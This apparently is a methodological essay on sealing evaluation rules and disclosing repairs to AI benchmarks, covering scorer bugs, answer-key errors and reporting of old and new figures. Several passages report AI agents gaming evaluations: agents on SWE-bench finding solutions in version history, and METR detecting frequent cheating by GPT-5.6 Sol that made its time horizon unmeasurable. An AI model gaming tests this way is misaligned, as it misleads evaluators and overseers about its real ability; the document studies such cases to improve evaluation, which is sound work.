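The unopened digests look like random characters, so readers can't learn anything from them about what was sealed. Readers need to know how many there are. A team can help by publishing all its seals in one place under one name and promising in advance to open every one. It should also state before the run which sealed scorer will give the official result. Kumar and colleagues follow part of this advice by reporting every clause in their ledger, including those that failed and two that they never ran. Because the repository is private, outsiders can't rule out a second ledger.

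A chain of freezes like Shen and Zhong's makes it hard to remove a version from the middle without leaving a gap, but it doesn't stop someone from keeping several chains and publishing only one.

### Sealed rules can be wrong, and people can ignore them

A seal preserves a rule whether or not the rule is good. Shen and Zhong had frozen a condition for which error-correcting codes they would use to test one guarantee. The condition counts how many errors of any type a code can correct. Repetition codes correct only one type of error, so their count is zero, and the condition excluded all of them. Shen and Zhong describe the exclusion as a finding about their condition, not about how well the decoders work.

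A frozen prediction can also help expose a fault. Shen and Zhong had predicted that one of their checks would detect every corrupted correction they planted. It detected 215 of 219, which could easily have passed for a good result without the fixed prediction. The check was supposed to examine each problem in several equivalent forms, but they had given it only one. They repaired the check as the protocol prescribed, ran it again and got 219 of 219.

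Even sound rules leave room for judgment when they are written in ordinary language. One of Zhang's criteria is whether a proposed physical rule has a clear scope of application, and two language models decide whether an answer meets the criteria. A digest fixes a criterion's wording but not how a judge interprets it. Zhang therefore also specified in advance that a person decides the disputed cases if the two judges disagree on more than 25% of their verdicts for a world.

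A seal also doesn't show that anybody followed the plan. The plan for Kwon's test, which mixed fabricated claims with real ones, was sealed before measurement. It named four pieces of code and required fabricated and real claims to alternate. Kwon replaced one piece because it offered only one suitable real claim and the test needed three. Kwon also shuffled the claims instead of alternating them, so their order wouldn't reveal which were fabricated. Both changes seem sensible, and the paper reports them. But the plan's digest is still valid, so a reader who checked only the digest wouldn't know about either change.

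Another of Kwon's sealed documents required the paper to state that the outside tool's results partly reflect runs in which it produced no output. The tool produced no output in seven of 24 runs. Kwon left the statement out of the first draft and added it later. To find an omission like this, somebody has to read the sealed document alongside the finished paper, which is slower than comparing two digests and seems to happen less often.

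### Where to keep the record, and against which threat

The simplest remedy for doubtful dates is a public registry that records when a plan arrived and keeps a copy. This deals with backdating and lost versions. If the registry lists entries by author, readers can also count how many plans a team registered, although a team could hide some by using several names. Registries don't usually assess the quality of a plan, but with Registered Reports, reviewers assess the methods before the research takes place.

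An archive deposit also gives an outside party a copy, but its timing limits what it can prove. Shen and Zhong deposited their manifests, protocols, errata and code, as they stood at publication, in Zenodo, a public research archive. Readers can detect any change made since then. The deposit can't independently confirm that the protocols came before the experiments, because it came after both, so that claim still depends on the dates in the project's own git history. If they had deposited each protocol when they wrote it, the archive's records could have confirmed the order as well.

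Pardasani and Singh ran a small pilot that looked for bias in judges that know which model wrote an answer. They propose keeping the record on a blockchain, a shared ledger in which each block of entries contains the hash of the previous block. A model acting as judge scores an answer without being told who wrote it. The judge's software combines the score with a secret random value and records the hash on the ledger. The model that wrote the answer reveals its identity only after the hash is recorded. The judge's software then submits the score and the random value, and a program on the ledger checks that they match the hash.

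If this works as intended, nobody can change a score after learning who gave the answer. But it doesn't lock the scoring rule, so the 200-task team's problem would remain. It also can't stop an operator from running the judge several times in private and committing to the score they like best.

The demonstration doesn't provide an outside date either. Pardasani and Singh ran it on Anvil, a test ledger that developers usually run on their own computers, and the log they show has two blocks stamped with the same second. This is enough to show that the mechanism works, but independent evidence of time requires a ledger that other people maintain. A team without blockchain expertise could get much the same benefit by posting its digest in a public registry or sending it to two competitors who have a reason to expose cheating.

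These remedies mainly address hindsight, the risk that people change rules or verdicts after learning something. Leaked questions are a different threat, because a model trained on a benchmark's questions gets an inflated score even if the team sealed its rules years earlier and followed every one. Preventing this requires controlling who sees the questions. Hashed answer keys partly help by keeping the answers out of public text. Google DeepMind's double-blind evaluation pilot (August 2026) also addresses leaks more than hindsight. A developer that never sees the questions can't train on them, but an evaluator who has seen the scores can still be tempted to adjust the scorer.

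| Remedy | Who vouches for the date | Main threat it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public registry | The registry | Backdated or altered plans | Private runs before registration, and bad rules |
| Archive deposit | The archive, from the day of deposit | Later changes and lost versions | The order of events before the deposit |
| Blockchain commit-reveal | The network, if outsiders maintain it | Scores changed after the reveal | Repeated private scoring, and bad rules |
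| Hidden questions or answers | Nobody, unless the team adds a timestamp | Leaks into training data | Changes to the scoring after the results |

Keeping a benchmark's questions and answers secret protects against leaks, but it can make it harder to detect repairs influenced by the results. Outsiders can't read the rejected answers and notice, for example, that the scorer mishandles commas, or judge whether a later repair was necessary. A benchmark owner could reduce this conflict by committing to the hidden material with a dated hash, letting a few outside reviewers read it under confidentiality, and publishing everything when the benchmark is retired.

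The main risk for the 200-task team is hindsight, since it has already seen the score. Before it repairs anything, it could deposit the old scorer, the answer key and all 200 stored answers with an outside archive. Anyone could then check later that the team repaired the scorer it had used and rescored the same 200 answers, though the deposit won't prove that the original freeze was genuine.

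## Which repairs are legitimate and how to disclose them

Whether the team may make a repair depends on what went wrong and on whether the team already had data when it found out. Depositing a copy of the old scorer and answers lets readers see what the team started from, but it doesn't make a repair legitimate.

### Crashes, impossible settings and silent bugs

In *Patching the Protocol*, Chen and colleagues classify repairs by kind of defect and by timing. An environmental defect is a failure in the infrastructure around a measurement, such as a crash. A feasibility defect is a design flaw in which the chosen settings rule out a meaningful result, even if the code runs perfectly. With a correctness defect, the code runs normally but produces plausible numbers that measure the wrong thing.

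The examples come from the team's own three studies, in which a language model proposed rules that had to pass a checking program before the team scored them on new test problems.

The first study, about scheduling jobs in a factory, had an environmental defect. The software generated problems in pairs, one for training and one for testing. It crashed after saving 37 pairs because the next test problem had no workable schedule within 40 days. The frozen plan required a redraw for any such problem, but the code redrew only training problems. The team extended the redraw to test problems.

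The team justified keeping the 37 pairs by checking that each test problem in them had a workable schedule, and it released the problems and the checking code. Chen and colleagues call this a verifiable non-impact claim, a statement that a repair did not affect the collected data, with a check that readers can run.

The claim covers only one property, and only for the first 37 pairs. The checker can also have bugs, so Chen and colleagues want such checks to be short and separately testable. Still, the claim seems sound. The old code stopped at the first test problem without a workable schedule, so the repaired code would presumably have produced the same 37 pairs.

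The second study had a feasibility defect. The language model had to design payment rules, with a total budget of 50, for 20 workers who reported their own costs and abilities. The checking program accepted a rule only if no worker lost money by taking part and none could gain by lying. A trial run on one pair of problems produced no acceptable rule, so the team worked through the numbers by hand.

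If pay depended on what workers reported, somebody could profit from a false report, so in practice everyone had to receive the same amount. The worst-placed worker had a cost of 2.0 per unit of effort and a task that took 1.5 units, so they needed at least 2.0 × 1.5 = 3. Paying 3 to each of 20 workers costs 60, so no rule could stay within the budget of 50. The team raised the budget to 100. If it had missed the problem, it would have measured an acceptance rate of zero and might have concluded that language models can't design payment rules.

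The third study had the silent bug described at the start, which gave all candidates the same score. The repaired function works on its own copy of the data, so scoring a candidate twice gives the same result. Chen and colleagues recommend spending most review effort on silent bugs, because crashes are obvious without review.

The team found the second and third defects before collecting any data, so it only had to discard the trial outputs and record the changes. After data collection, it would allow an environmental repair with a statement that the repair did not affect the results, and perhaps a feasibility repair, but no change to the scoring.

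### What three self-audited cases can support

The cases cover only three of the six combinations of defect type (three kinds) and timing (before or after results). They do not include the 200-task team's situation, a scoring fault found after the data were in. The people who made the repairs also classified them.

Chen and colleagues found that each study needed exactly one repair, partly because they counted entries in the change log, and the entry for the payment study combined four changes. One of these let simulated workers refuse unprofitable offers, which changed how the simulation calculated welfare, the study's outcome. Chen and colleagues regard this change as making a frozen criterion work as intended. A sceptic could call it a new measure, although it did little harm because no data existed yet.

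A more serious gap is that Chen and colleagues had no rule for choosing a new value. Any budget of at least 60 would have removed the contradiction, and a larger budget makes acceptable rules easier to find. They recorded why they chose 100, but they admit that their nine-item checklist covers how a team reports a repair, not which value it picks.

The third study shows why it still helps to write the reason down. The plan included tests with 50, 80 and 100 tasks, and the team replaced 50 with 60. It said it rejected 80 and 100 because both exceed the workers' total capacity of 90, but 80 does not. There may be a better reason, such as the time limits on the tasks. Readers can notice the mistake only because the team published its reasoning.

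Each item on the checklist played a part in at least one of the studies. This is weak support for the checklist, because the team drew it up from those same studies and no outside group has tried it.

### Scoring repairs that readers can check

Chen and colleagues conjecture that a scoring repair generally can't support a claim that the repair had no impact. If the claim is about the old score, this is nearly true by definition, because a repair that changes verdicts usually changes the score. But a team that kept the outputs the scorer judged can show that the repair left them unchanged and list every verdict that changed. In the τ-bench replay, the original success rate changed, but anyone with the saved tool calls can recompute the corrected rate.

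Rescoring only works if the scorer had no influence on the outputs. In two of the three studies by Chen and colleagues, the checking program sent its list of violations back to the language model, which could use it for the next proposal. A faulty checker would have changed the model's proposals, and rescoring could not recover what the model would otherwise have written. The conjecture may therefore be right for studies like theirs. In the 200-task benchmark, however, the model answered without seeing any verdicts, so the scorer could not have influenced its answers.

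In the *ROBODX* benchmark (Dan, 2026), language models repair faults that Dan planted in a simulated robot's navigation software, and a hidden program called the verifier drives the repaired robot through test missions. After obtaining results, Dan added a check to the verifier and applied it to 3,307 stored repairs that had passed. No verdict changed. The failed repairs didn't need rechecking, because an extra requirement can only turn passes into failures. Dan can therefore claim that the change to the verifier affected none of the results.

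The other change did affect verdicts. One hidden test had rejected a correct formula because the formula's steps were in a different order from the reference. Dan replaced the test with checks on how the formula should behave and regraded ten failed submissions, of which six passed. Regrading only failures is riskier in this case, because a replacement test can be stricter than the old one in some respects and more lenient in others. The published list of changes includes no regrading of passes.

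### Reporting two numbers side by side

When a repair changes a result, readers need the old and new figures together. Moutesidis gives both for a repair to the frozen list of 20 known security holes in his study of a security-testing agent. One hole, which let an attacker log in by inserting database commands into the login form, was on the list twice under different names. The agent found it in all 20 runs and was credited twice each time.

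The frozen medians were 0.25 (five of 20 entries) with the verifier stage and 0.20 (four of 20) without it. Removing the duplicate entry changes them to 0.211 (four of 19) and 0.158 (three of 19). Moutesidis kept the frozen figures in his main results table and gave the corrected ones in a note below the table and in the text.

The significance test gives the same *p*-value for both lists because it uses only the order of the runs. Removing the duplicate changes each run's score from *k*/20 to (*k* − 1)/19, which leaves that order unchanged. The correction therefore matters for estimating how many holes the agent finds, but not for comparing its two versions. Moutesidis used the corrected list in his next preregistered study, where nobody had to choose between two results.

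Two figures may not be enough if readers have reason to doubt the correction itself. In *CAUSALVERIFY*, Zhang, Parra and colleagues (2026) test whether code written by language models estimates the right causal effect from a dataset. They had recorded whether each effect was positive or negative, and they used these signs to judge the direction that each model stated in words. After the models had answered, the researchers found that a bug had affected the signs for seven datasets, and they corrected those signs.

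They also recalculated their result without the seven datasets. The ranking of models by stated direction was still almost unrelated to their ranking by correct estimates (rank correlation 0.10). Readers who don't trust the corrected signs can rely on this figure, because it doesn't use them. Leaving out seven disputed items from 100 loses little data, but leaving out forty would lose much more.

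Zhang and colleagues also changed their scorer three times after collecting most of the outputs. Among analyses that ran without an error, the share marked wrong fell from 56.1% to 33.1% and then to 15.5%. One change was to stop using the effect planted in the data generator as the reference value and instead use the estimate that a standard method gives on the actual dataset. A random sample rarely reproduces the planted effect exactly, so even a good analysis will miss it.

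The drop is so large that the first figure would have misled anyone who quoted it. We have some reasons to trust the last one. On the 42 datasets where the two reference values roughly agree, 14.9% of analyses are wrong, so the result doesn't depend much on which reference is better. The changes also weakened the paper's main claim that code can run and still give the wrong answer. The models ranked in the same order under the first and last scorers.

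Sometimes only part of a comparison holds up after a repair. Dan's benchmark includes 97 real software faults, and an overloaded computer had made some tests fail. Dan regraded 47 failed results once at lower load, and 25 passed. Claude Opus 5.5 leads GPT 6.1 by 88 tasks to 85 on the original results but trails it by 91 to 93 after regrading. Claude Haiku 5.5 is last both times, with 74 and 81. Dan reports both sets of results and concludes only that Haiku is the weakest, because they don't support anything more. The second set isn't a full correction, because Dan regraded only failures, not passes.

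### Change lists and version numbers

A team that makes many late changes can't explain each one next to the number it affects, so Dan lists more than a dozen in a table with columns for what changed, why, and which reported number it affects. In one entry, the list of possible diagnoses had given away the right answer, so Dan rebalanced it and reran every diagnosis test. In another, a full disk had spoiled the grading of four results.

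These entries mostly follow the rule Xiao and Cai proposed, with new runs when the models' inputs changed and regrading when only the scoring changed. The table's main weakness is that it rarely gives the previous value of an affected number. Dan kept the superseded result files, so a reader can work out how much a number changed, but a fourth column with the previous values would have made that unnecessary.

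Zhang and colleagues keep a dated list of amendments, numbered 1.0 to 1.6. They state what prompted each change made after evidence came in, and they mark two amendments as made with knowledge of the results. Two later audits changed no pass or fail verdict but exposed an error in a presentation column. The team published a labelled erratum beside the original column instead of replacing it.

Benchmarks that other people use also need version numbers. For *MALICIOUS SKILLBENCH*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 9,740 "skills", packages of instructions that users install for AI agents, and labelled 7,505 of them malicious. They promise never to change the collection used in the paper. They may clarify the documentation and note this in a change log, but correcting a label or the content requires a new release. If a correction affects the split into training and test sets, they must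 redo the split and recalculate the results.

Anyone who reports a result on this benchmark should name the release, the evaluation protocol, the form of the input, the model and its settings, and the metrics. Two detectors that both score 90% may have been tested against different labels, and a version number lets readers see that. These rules are for future maintenance, and the paper describes no label correction made under them, so it is too early to know whether people will follow them.

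### Runs that turn out to be invalid

A result can be worthless even when the scorer and answer key are both right, for instance because the model looked up the answer. On SWE-bench, agents could find solutions in the version history of the project they were working on. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) notes that outsiders could assess how this loophole had affected the leaderboard because the benchmark's public repository held logs of the submissions. They could not have identified which agents had cheated from the final scores alone.

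After finding such runs, the evaluator has to decide how to count them. Suppose ten of the 140 passes in the 200-task benchmark came from looking up the answer. Counting them as failures gives a score of 130 out of 200, or 65%, while discarding them gives 130 out of 190, or 68.4%. Discarding them amounts to assuming that the model would have done as well on those ten tasks as on the others, which is probably too generous if models cheat mainly on hard tasks.

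CAISI suggests that evaluators can find and discard rule-breaking runs by hand if they are rare, or have an automated judge mark them as failures if they are common. This is practical, but evaluators learn how common cheating is only after the runs, when they can see how each choice would affect the score. It would be safer to choose the treatment in advance.

Evaluators also need to tell models the rules. CAISI had told models on CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, not to look up "any additional information" about a vulnerability, although it considered downloading the program's source code reasonable. This put models that followed the instruction at a disadvantage to those that ignored it. CAISI rewrote the rule to permit such downloads. A fair comparison needs new runs under the new rule, because models that followed the old one didn't use the source code, and rescoring can't correct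 for that.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had a harder case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gives models software tasks and estimates their 50% time horizon, the length of task they complete half the time, measured by how long it takes a skilled human. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. R&D World, a trade magazine, reports three estimates.

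| How METR counted runs with cheating | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) |
| As successes | Over 270 hours |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. With the runs discarded, the interval extends past five years of full-time work, so that estimate puts almost no upper limit on the horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that discarding the runs meant losing data from some of the most informative tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks take a human 16 hours or more, so even without cheating, METR could not have reliably measured a horizon of 71 or 270 hours.

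METR gave all three estimates and considered none of them a robust measurement. Its rule, set before it saw these results, was to count cheating as failure, which gave 11.3 hours. A strict reader might have wanted METR to report that figure and leave the others in a footnote. The rule is sensible if the question is how often the model does the work as asked, but the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly, so the figure may understate its ability. When defensible ways of counting differ this much, reporting them side by side mainly shows readers that the measurement failed.

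METR also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its post, because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. Nothing suggests this changed the estimates, but readers should know when the company that built the model can block a report about it.

### A correction to the fitted curve

Some repairs change the result without changing any output or verdict. METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to its successes and failures on tasks of different lengths, then finding the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. In March, METR (2026) described a mistake it had made in the regularization, the part of the fitting that discourages extreme values. Fixing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less.

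METR notes that its results become more sensitive to such choices as models approach the limits of its tasks. When a model completes nearly every task, there is little data around the point where it would fail half the time, so the estimate depends more on the assumed shape of the curve. The fix lowered the recent horizons most, so it should also make the growth between early and recent models look slightly slower.

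Chen and colleagues' red line covers any rule that computes the outcome, so this would count as a change to scoring. But anyone with the run data can easily verify the change by fitting both curves. Keeping the mistaken horizons as official would have protected little, though METR still needed to publish the size of the change because people had already quoted the old values.

The version label doesn't fully solve this problem. METR (2026) adopted the name Time Horizon 1.1 when it expanded its tasks from 170 to 228 in January, and still used that name when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, after the March fix. The label identifies the tasks but not the analysis, so anyone comparing two version 1.1 figures also needs to know when METR calculated them.

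### Five defects in the 200-task benchmark

In most of these examples, the people who made a repair also decided that it was legitimate. In small projects they had little alternative, and their disclosures let others disagree. But when people use a benchmark to choose between models, the team that built one of the models shouldn't decide alone. The table applies the distinctions above to five defects that the 200-task team might discover after its run.

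| Defect | What to do | Who decides | What to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| The run crashes after 120 tasks | Keep the 120 answers and run the other 80 | The team, under a rule written before the run | The crash log and a check of the 120 answers that readers can repeat |
| The answer key gives 17 × 6 as 112 | Rescore every model's stored answers | Two people who haven't seen the models' answers | Both keys, the reason and every changed verdict |
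| The scorer can't read commas | Rescore all 200 answers for every model | An outside reviewer, after the team proposes a fix | Both scorers, both scores and every changed verdict |
| A question has two reasonable readings | Exclude it for every model, or rewrite it and rerun | Reviewers who see all 200 questions but no scores | The question, the reason, and the scores with and without it |
| The team now prefers a looser rounding tolerance | Keep the frozen score and only report the alternative | The benchmark's maintainers, for the next version | The frozen score and the scores at several tolerances |

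The crash is the simplest case if it was unrelated to the model's answers. If an extremely long answer caused it, the team can't treat that task as an infrastructure failure, because a model that produces unusable answers would then get a second chance. The team should also continue the run rather than restart it, because a disappointing score on the first 120 tasks would give it a reason to prefer a fresh start. If the company has changed the model in the meantime, all 200 tasks need new answers, and the team should also publish the partial result.

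When an answer key gives 112 for 17 × 6, nobody disputes that the answer should be 102. But the team may find only the errors that hurt its own model, so it should have the whole key checked. Any model that answered 112 must lose its point, including the team's own.

The team can call 73% the corrected score on these tasks if the comma repair restores all six wrongly rejected answers, the task text already made those answers correct, and the team reports the frozen score of 70% beside the new one. It would still have to test the repaired scorer on fresh answers before claiming that the scorer is more accurate in general.

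Under Xiao and Cai's rule, the team may exclude the ambiguous question but can't rescore old answers to it with a new key. Suppose reviewers find four such questions, one of which the model had passed. Its score without them is 139 out of 196, or 70.9%. If the reviewers had checked only the questions the model failed and found four ambiguous ones, the score would be 140 out of 196, or 71.4%. The difference is small with four questions but grows quickly if the standard for ambiguity is loose.

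Another part of CausalVerify shows how much such decisions can change a result. Models wrote research designs before seeing the data, and reviewers compared each one with a reference design. In the first verdicts, only 23 of 187 designs (12.3%) had no serious mismatch. Dropping one category of mismatch raised the number to 55. After reading the verdicts, Zhang and colleagues then voided 318 mismatches on points that the models' instructions had left open, and 140 designs (74.9%) passed. They applied the same standard to every model, and penalizing models for information they weren't given would have been unfair. But a pass rate that rises from 12% to 75% reflects the reviewers' standard as much as the models' ability, and Zhang and colleagues base no claim on its level.

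The rounding tolerance differs from the other defects because nobody can point to an error. If the frozen rule allowed answers to be off by 1% and the team now prefers 5%, the change may well be sensible, but the task text doesn't require it. The team can publish the score at 1%, 2%, 5% and 10% so readers can see whether the choice matters. Of the CausalVerify analyses that run, 27.2% are judged wrong with a tolerance of 10%, 15.5% with the official 50%, and 14.1% with 100%. The ranking of models is the same at every tolerance tested, so the choice matters to readers who want to know how often the analyses are wrong, but not to those who only want to know which model is best. For the next version, the maintainers should fix the tolerance before any model runs on it.
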